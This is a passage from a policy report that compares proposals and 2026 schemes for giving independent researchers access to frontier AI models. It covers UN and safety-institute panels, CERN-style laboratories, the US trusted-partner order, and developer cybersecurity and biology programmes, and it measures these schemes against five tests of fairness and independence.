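The safety institute's answer seems the best starting point, because it gives the public a result and a method without giving 40 more people access to the model. A small group of panel members could then check the institute's records in a reading room, especially if governments doubted a foreign institute's work. Using two institutes from different countries would be even better, if both could get access to the model.

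The International AI Safety Report is probably the better place to try this first. It concentrates on advanced AI, and its chair can decide how to use an answer without getting 40 people to agree. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended a similar split between a fast, independent report on advanced AI and a broader, more political UN process. They hoped the UN would draw on the independent report, as the UN's panel has now done.

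Much of the UN panel's work doesn't depend on unreleased models. In its November brief, the panel told countries they could also use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). For questions about schools, jobs or neglected languages, evidence about how people use today's systems is usually more helpful than early access to the next ones.

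The General Assembly may reconsider the UN panel's terms during a review planned for 2027, when the panel could seek a firmer right to question developers or institutes. An amendment could let the panel commission tests and require members to withdraw when the evidence concerns their employer or its competitors. The panel has no enforcement power, so it still couldn't oblige a developer to answer, but it could publish the names of those that refused.

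## International research facilities modelled on CERN

A scientific panel has to ask somebody else to run its tests. Some scientists and politicians would rather pool several countries' money to build a laboratory that could run them. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase.

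*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of facility that matter for model access: a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train its own frontier models, and a "CERN for AI Safety", which would work on understanding and controlling how AI systems behave. The safety laboratory could be a clearinghouse if developers supplied the models and outside teams could apply to use them. The frontier laboratory would be another developer, though it could offer its own models to researchers through a clearinghouse.

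### What CERN's founders agreed

Twelve European countries approved a draft treaty after 18 months of work, according to CERN's *The convention is complete*. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) came into force in September 1954. It limits the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, rules out work for military requirements, and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. It also bars staff from taking instructions from any government.

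CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. If three countries with national incomes of €4 trillion, €3 trillion and €1 trillion shared a laboratory that cost €100 million a year on these terms, they would pay €50 million, €37.5 million and €12.5 million respectively. CERN's budget needs two thirds of the votes, so under the same rule the two smaller countries could pass a budget that the largest opposed.

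The treaty also lets the laboratory invite outsiders to work there under the director-general's authority. Most of the scientists who use CERN's machines work for universities and institutes elsewhere. They propose an experiment, a committee of physicists reviews it, and CERN gives approved teams time on the accelerator. This is close to what a clearinghouse would do, except that CERN owns the accelerator and doesn't need a company's permission to share it.

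### A safety laboratory that borrows models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. The project would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers, and leading experts from around the world to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Unlike CERN, it would not have to belong to governments. Ho and colleagues expect the US and British governments, AI developers and civil society groups to start it, and want a broad membership in the long run. The project would publish what it learned about safety. Members could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

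The project would get its models through agreements with the leading developers, which Ho and colleagues name as one of its two main challenges. Developers might refuse to give adequate access because participants could steal or reconstruct a model. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, limiting what each participant sees, and using structured access and internal reviews. They add that people who study a model's internals need its weights and architecture, but perhaps not those of the newest model.

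That last point suggests a bargain that Ho and colleagues don't spell out. Developers could deposit older models at the laboratory, say a year after replacing them, and offer newer ones only through an interface. The developer then couldn't change a deposited model during a study or read the researchers' logs. The team studying whether updates make false answers about voting more likely could compare several deposited versions. The political scientists would still depend on the interface, because they need an unreleased model. Some developers might refuse even this, since an old model can reveal a lot about how its successor works.

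The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Ho and colleagues think these researchers may do better work close to the models' development, so they suggest that company researchers could hold joint posts or advise the project. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* adds that developers might do less safety research of their own if an international project did it for them.

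Joint posts would create conflicts of interest in a clearinghouse, since an OpenAI employee with a second job there might see Anthropic's models. CERN's visitors avoid most of these conflicts because they keep their university jobs and come to do a particular experiment. Ho and colleagues mostly describe experts whom the project would recruit, and they don't say how an outside team would apply. Under their proposal, developers would grant access to the project, which would pass it on to its own researchers, so the political scientists might have to join the staff. To become a clearinghouse, the project would need to accept applications from visitors.

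Ho and colleagues also describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that the industry serves badly. Its main purpose isn't independent criticism of the models, though it could give experts a head start in studying threats that similar systems might pose later. Its members would decide who got access and might require recipients to join an agreement on AI rules.

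### A European laboratory that trains its own

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives a much more detailed plan for a laboratory that builds models. The laboratory would try to make trustworthy general-purpose AI, then apply it to problems such as cybersecurity and managing power grids. At least a quarter of its resources would go to basic research, including research on how models work internally.

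The plan would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU and member countries would provide most of the initial money, and companies would provide some. Letting independent researchers study existing models doesn't require a plan this expensive. The illustrative clearinghouse described under vetting would cost $3.4 million a year, excluding computing and secure facilities.

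The laboratory's programme directors would fund some projects at universities and companies across Europe, while in-house teams would do the most sensitive work with very little outside collaboration. Petropoulos and colleagues compare this to a building where some partners stay in the lobby and only the most trusted get keys to the vault. Access to a helpful-only version of a powerful model would probably be limited to the most trusted partners.

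Political representatives from the member countries would sit on the main board. Unlike at CERN, their votes would partly depend on how much each country paid. The blueprint gives no formula, but if half of the voting power in the earlier example were shared equally and half were allocated in proportion to funding, the largest country would have about 42% of the vote. It could then block any decision that required a two-thirds majority. This could affect access because the board would approve major decisions about releasing models, with advice from an independent Scaling and Deployment Board.

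The laboratory would restrict access more tightly as its models became more dangerous. At first it would let anyone download them. If that became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified companies in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and let customers use them through a service. The plan is mainly meant to get useful technology to businesses. An academic could study a downloadable model without asking, but would need the laboratory's permission to examine one it kept on its own machines.

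The laboratory would then have the same conflict of interest as any other developer. If the political scientists found that its model could swing an election, governments that had spent €30 billion on it would have a reason to keep the finding quiet. A second board, the Mission Alignment Board, would carry out audits and publish parts of them without interference from management. But its members would propose their own successors, subject to the political board's approval. Independent researchers would be better off if an outside clearinghouse reviewed their applications.

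The founding members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members could vote and use the more sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work. Universities in other countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules. The plan would not give researchers access to American companies' closed models, so European researchers would still have to ask those companies for access.

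Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty like CERN's because it would take too long. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body that the EU can set up under its existing treaties. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is a Joint Undertaking that began operating ten months after it was proposed. It then had trouble hiring specialists and had only 36 staff in 2023, which suggests that a laboratory competing with AI companies for engineers could also struggle to hire.

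### The scientists' letter of October 2026

In an October 2026 letter, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for another kind of international body. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The body would set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents that the public could eventually read. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the scientists blamed some of that year's incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

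The scientists want developers to keep new frontier models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Outside researchers could not then use these models remotely and would have to travel to the machines, as visiting physicists do at CERN, so the rule would make a physical research site more useful. The reported demands do not include access for researchers.

The table compares the proposals.

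| Proposal | Models it would use | Who would grant access | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Developers' models | Developers by agreement, then the project | Mainly experts it recruits |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Models it buys or develops | The organisation and its members | Member countries and underserved groups |
| European laboratory (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Its own | Its managers, with its political board deciding major releases | Staff, partners, licensed companies, and the public for safer models |
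| International oversight body (October letter) | Developers' models that can carry out cyberattacks | Not specified | Independent overseers |

### How far the comparison with physics holds

When CERN opened, no company was selling access to particle accelerators, so its members could build and share one without hurting anyone's business. A safety laboratory that borrowed AI models would depend on private companies, which could withdraw them. The US government could also keep every American model out if the laboratory adopted the clause in CERN's treaty that lets members withhold information when they think sharing it would harm their security. The clause does little damage at CERN because CERN owns its machines.

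Petropoulos and colleagues propose building a public model. They acknowledge that its competitors are rich, with Microsoft alone planning to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. But they point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model with relatively little money, and argue that the developer with the biggest budget won't always win. They may be right that a public laboratory could build a good model, but what researchers learned from it might not apply to a commercial model with different training and safeguards. Political scientists, for example, can't find out how persuasive OpenAI's next model is by testing a European one.

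*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* offers another argument for a shared laboratory. If every additional frontier developer brings large safety and security risks, it may be more efficient to do much of the work in one international institution. This only helps if the institution replaces other developers, because otherwise it adds another organisation whose models could be stolen.

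Misuse is a bigger concern in AI than in high-energy physics. CERN can publish openly because no one can do much harm with a record of particle collisions. Both Ho's project and the European laboratory would reduce the risk of misuse by limiting what most people could see. That is sensible, but it gives up some of the openness that makes CERN attractive, and does so in the work where outside scrutiny matters most. A facility could still let an independent reader decide which details are too dangerous to publish, as under the standard agreement, and publish the rest.

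A ban on military work would also be harder to apply. The cyberattack team from the first section wants to measure a danger, but an army could use the same tests to choose a weapon. The facility could refuse projects for armed forces but allow independent safety tests if the researchers could publish the results. Some governments that want AI for defence might then leave. Petropoulos and colleagues include stronger European security among their laboratory's aims.

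CERN isn't entirely free of politics either. In 2024 it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

Physics also moves more slowly than AI. CERN expects to finish its current upgrade around 2030. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, reports that the science for its next collider is settled but the funding isn't. Physicists can plan that far ahead because an accelerator stays useful for decades. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. Replacing €25 billion of equipment that often would cost their proposed laboratory more than €6 billion a year, without adding any capacity. They accept that the first €35 billion wouldn't last and want long-term commitments from members.

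A laboratory that borrowed models could avoid most of this expense, because developers would keep running the newest models on their own machines. It might need only offices, secure rooms and enough computers for the deposited models. It could also start with a contract between a few developers and institutes instead of a treaty. The National Deep Inference Fabric, described earlier, already lets visiting researchers share a machine, but it hosts only open models.

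### What the EU has paid for

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025: "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva." The EU announced plans for €200 billion of AI investment, including huge data centres known as gigafactories. But a Commission spokeswoman, explaining why Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might be excluded, said the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*.

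The EU launched a pilot of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) that November. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* also calls it "CERN for AI", but RAISE is a virtual institute with no central laboratory. It pools computing power, data and funding, and has a pilot budget of €107 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025). That is about 0.3% of what the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would cost in its first three years.

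The pilot's funding includes €75 million for research networks and doctoral training and €3 million for a project to connect European scientists who use AI, according to Universitat de Lleida's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* reports that another €600 million will pay for dedicated access to gigafactories. The EU also plans to double its main research programme's annual AI spending to more than €3 billion.

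This money mostly helps scientists use AI in their own fields. According to slides from the Slovenian government, one of the 2026 calls for research networks is aimed mainly at materials scientists, and nobody was planning follow-up funding at the time. Another call, for a "Science for AI" part of RAISE, sounds closer to research on the models themselves. DevelopmentAid's *Horizon Europe (2021–2027)* lists AI institutes and research organisations with AI branches as eligible, and says organisations established in China can't apply.

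RAISE doesn't seem to include access to closed models. A researcher could use its computing power to train a model or study an open one, but would still have to ask a company for a helpful-only version of a commercial model.

In a submission to the Commission, the Centre for Future Generations said RAISE could grow into the research hub of a CERN for AI if the EU designed it properly. The Science Business viewpoint article *The European Commission is playing with words*, however, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short and that Europe needs one large research centre. RAISE was still a pilot at the end of August 2026, when the Commission was recruiting scientists for the pilot's academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

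CERN agreed in October 2026 to develop a physics model with the French company Mistral, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. CERN wants to share the resulting technology with other physicists, and it will give Mistral access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets. A clearinghouse would need the reverse, with companies opening their models to public researchers.

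RAISE could try to arrange researcher access to frontier models without waiting for a €30 billion laboratory. A year's salaries for the illustrative clearinghouse would come to about €3 million, the same as the pilot's project for connecting scientists. The advisory board could ask the Commission to fund a small office to negotiate with developers and review applications from European researchers. The office would still need at least one developer willing to sign an agreement.

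## Who grants access in 2026, measured against the proposals

No clearinghouse exists, but governments and developers already decide who can use a frontier model early, cheaply or with fewer safeguards. The earlier proposals suggest five tests for their schemes:

- Several developers take part.
- Someone other than the developer decides who gets access.
- The criteria are public.
- Researchers get deeper access than ordinary customers.
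- Refused applicants can appeal.

A scheme can fail most of these tests and still be useful. A chemist who gets free credits from Anthropic doesn't need a way to appeal. The tests matter more to people like the political scientists, because a developer might prefer that their question go unanswered.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

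The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model "to other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, the partners' early access should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

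*Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (Associated Press, in Magnolia Tribune, 2026) described the window as up to a month before public release. But the order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, and doesn't specify how long they may have it before the public does.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the government could get roughly the time that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators, but independent researchers get none. The order's third section mentions researchers only once, where it directs agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The political scientists might see a test result, but the order gives them no way to request access to the model.

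Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the government more likely to test what the public will use, but it does little about models that a developer's own staff have been using for months.

The order's second section creates the separate AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle. It gathers reports of software flaws, checks them and coordinates the patches. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything. The experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could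 help organisations decide what to patch first.

Another clause covers access to models. It directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help public bodies and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The clause lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, but the order does not mention universities.

### Who became a trusted partner

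De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, that roughly 100 organisations had access by early August and that nobody had published the eligibility criteria. She warned that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate access.

Her figure probably comes from the list for a single model. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that in late June the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and institutions. An unnamed source in GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use* said many of them already belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for organisations that secure critical software. If that's right, the government mostly approved organisations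 Anthropic had already picked.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a shorter list of 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quartz (2026). Accounts differ on who approved them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, other OpenAI executives said that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, and that they couldn't share details of how the White House approved names. When OpenAI prepared a wider release in July, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had not given its approval, because OpenAI didn't need it.

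The official was right about the order, which rules out mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department had issued its directive against Anthropic only two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The centre regularly criticises this administration, but an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute raised a similar concern. He warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies they were in conflict with, according to comments relayed by Tom's Hardware.

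The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example directly relevant to the persuasion study. Under secret rules, the government could give the Republican National Committee access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened. If it did, a campaign could use the model on voters before any independent researcher had measured how persuasive it was.

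The government's role therefore only partly meets the second test. Officials can influence whom a developer admits, but the order doesn't let them force a developer to admit a critic. The order also gives refused applicants no appeal, and it includes the standard clause that it creates no enforceable rights. De Mooy wants developers to be able to challenge the government's decisions, but an organisation left off the list would need a separate right to do so.

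### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration's main argument for a light procedure is competition with China. Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May, saying he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with each model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 days a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

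Speed is also a reasonable concern when choosing partners. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, a hospital network needs it before attackers get something similar, and a long application process would give them time to catch up. This supports approving defenders quickly more than it supports hiding the rules, since applicants who know the criteria can prepare in advance.

Some secrecy is also easy to defend, because a published benchmark could show attackers which models are worth stealing and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. But the framework isn't classified. Asked about this, a White House official said only that the government wasn't "going to broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

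De Mooy suggests a compromise modeled on export control. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish what a trusted partner must do and how well it must protect a model, without revealing the benchmark.

Even the companies in the process may not have the framework's text. Axios (2026) reported in a September *Scoop* that officials presented the framework at a meeting in early August but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

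In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It also recommended that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Public criteria would satisfy the third test. The political scientists probably still wouldn't qualify, since the partners' role is to defend infrastructure.

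Little of this had changed by December. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including who had access to it. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September and set dates for some of its promises. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and they aim to have board committees meet by 31 January 2027. None of the dates reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerned the choice of trusted partners, and the criteria still seem to be secret.

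### Using a model is different from studying it

Developers' programmes reach far more academics than the government's scheme, but most of these programmes help scientists use AI in their own work. OpenAI offers individual accounts through ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. Anthropic's individual accounts and project credits for scientists, described under vetting, serve the same purpose.

If the political scientists each got a seat, they could ask the model to tidy their survey data, check their statistics or summarise earlier papers on persuasion. That might save them weeks of work, but they might still be unable to do their study, because the seat would not give them a helpful-only version of the model, a promise that the model would stay the same during the experiment, or permission to break the usage policy.

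OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program come closer to what researchers need. They provide credits that researchers can spend on experiments that send thousands of prompts to a model. But researchers usually get the same model as every other customer, with the same filters and, unless they have a helpful contact at the company, the same usage policy.

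Anyone comparing schemes should therefore count awards for studying models separately from awards for using them, which the developers' headline numbers don't do.

### Restricted programmes for cybersecurity and biology

Deeper access exists mainly for people who defend computer systems. In April, OpenAI vetted government and commercial applicants to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in the same way, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 40 organisations and withheld it from the public.

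Anthropic reorganised its scheme on 6 October. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals models with fewer safeguards, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers who have reported vulnerabilities before |
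| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | A small group of organisations, which Anthropic vets together with the US government |

The cyberattack team from the first section might qualify for access here. Its members could apply to the Defense tier as individuals if they had a record of reporting flaws, but they want to measure how much the model helps an attacker, which isn't obviously defensive work. The Red Team tier sounds more suitable, but their university would have to apply, and Anthropic would decide whether to let the team study how dangerous Anthropic's own product is.

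Anthropic says its Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of a limited number of partners. If that figure is roughly right, the programme has been very useful. But it counts faults in other people's systems, so it can't show whether outsiders would have found faults in Mythos if Anthropic had asked them to look.

The biology programmes also mostly serve users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, like OpenAI's scheme, gives eligible organisations specialised access. This may greatly help a drug company whose work keeps triggering the filters, but the programmes weren't designed for someone who wants to test whether those filters stop a bioterrorist.

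### What happens after the award

Lavinda, whose study supplied some of the figures on eligibility under vetting, also examined what happens after a developer or agency grants access. She started with 15 access programmes and excluded five, three because their deadlines had passed and two because their pages didn't explicitly mention AI. Frontier developers ran six of the remaining ten, universities or consortia ran three, and a public agency ran one.

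Two separate AI-assisted passes then classified the public terms of all ten, using the same instructions but without seeing each other's answers.

| What the public terms left out | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Any measure of use or outcomes | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Who is liable for use and added participants | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A clear path from award to intended use without further action by the institution | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

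The first row is the most reliable, because the results of the two passes matched for every programme. They matched for only six of the ten on liability, mainly because the duty to administer accounts was counted as a form of responsibility in one pass but not in the other. The last row is the least reliable. It combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones, and the results matched for only half the programmes.

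Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, but both passes found just three across all ten programmes. The rest of the study is more believable because she reported a result that went against her hypothesis.

She also followed one award at a US university, on which she was the lead researcher. A developer had given her group a 25-seat workspace. The university's policy told staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data, and what approval she needed. The system issued a ticket, but she had no substantive answer after 18 days, and the university still hadn't replied when she published.

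The developer could count those 25 seats as awarded before the team had clearance to use them as planned. A clearinghouse could have the same problem, because its standard agreement needs a university's signature. Getting that signature before approving individual teams would be safer. Lavinda wants universities to name who decides, what evidence they need and how long a decision should take.

The study can't show how common such delays are, because it has only one case, from the author's own university. Nor is 18 days very long for a university department. The sample is also small and mostly American, and the two AI-assisted passes may share the same misreadings. Lavinda left out programmes whose terms were behind a login, a confidentiality agreement or a sales contact. This excluded the most secretive programmes, so her sample probably makes the field look better than it is.

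### The schemes against the five tests

The embedded evaluators in the table are the outside teams working inside Anthropic and OpenAI under the agreements of autumn 2026.

| Scheme | Several developers | Someone else decides | Public criteria | Deeper access | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trusted partners | Yes, if they volunteer | Partly, with the government | No | Earlier, but the depth is unclear | None in the order |
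| Seats and credits for using AI in science | No | No | Mostly | No | Anthropic's science awards are final |
| Developers' credits for studying models | No | No | Mostly | Rarely | None known |
| Cybersecurity programmes | No, each developer runs its own | Only in Anthropic's top tier, with the government | In part | Yes | None known |
| Biology programmes | No, each developer runs its own | No | In part | Yes, for approved uses | None known |
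| Embedded evaluators | Two, under separate contracts | No | In part | Yes, the deepest | None for teams that aren't invited |
| Public research computing (US pilot) | Yes | Partly, within donors' limits | At least in outline | For open models | Unclear |
| Safety institutes (US and UK) | Yes | No, developers choose what to supply | No route for outside applicants | Yes, for their own staff | No |

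"None known" means the published terms and news reports don't describe an appeal. A developer may still reconsider a refusal if someone complains, especially if that person knows an employee.

No scheme passes all five tests. The public computing pilot comes closest on independence because the National Science Foundation reviews the applications, but it mostly provides computing power and ordinary access to closed models. The deepest access goes to embedded evaluators, whom the developers choose. No scheme seems to offer both a fairly independent decision and unusually deep access.

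The safety institutes have deep access and their own staff, but they can't pass that access on to the political scientists. Nor is their access guaranteed, since the British institute was excluded from the Mythos 5.1 tests. Outsiders may also learn less from the American institute than they used to. De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its model assessments.

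### Which proposals survived

Structured access, as Shevlane described it, is now the normal way to share a powerful closed model. Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers resemble the matrix that Kembery and Reed proposed, with different rules for different users and levels of risk. However, the tiers cover only cybersecurity, and Anthropic still sets the rules itself.

Some schemes let access expire, as Hurel and colleagues advise. Anthropic's biology verification lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work, according to Lavinda's data. An end date could interrupt a long study, so the political scientists would want to know the renewal terms before recruiting volunteers.

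Other proposals changed a lot in practice. Longpre and colleagues wanted universities to vet researchers and give them protected access for safety tests. Under Anthropic's plan for scientists, a lead researcher can add lab members once the company has verified the group. This delegates a little of the vetting, but for scientific work rather than tests that break the usage policy. The public host that Anderljung and colleagues proposed became a pilot in which donors could exclude topics.

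The US trusted-partner scheme kept the proposals' idea that someone outside the company should have a say in who gets access. It gave that role to security officials, who have their own reasons to favour some applicants, and dropped the public criteria the proposals had included.

The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed doesn't seem to exist anywhere, although it would have cost little and left the final decision with developers. The independent access programme that Harrington and Vermeulen recommended is also missing, in both its voluntary and mandatory forms. The EU's law on platform data is closest to the mandatory form, but it covers companies' data rather than AI models, and regulators had approved no applications for non-public data by mid-September.
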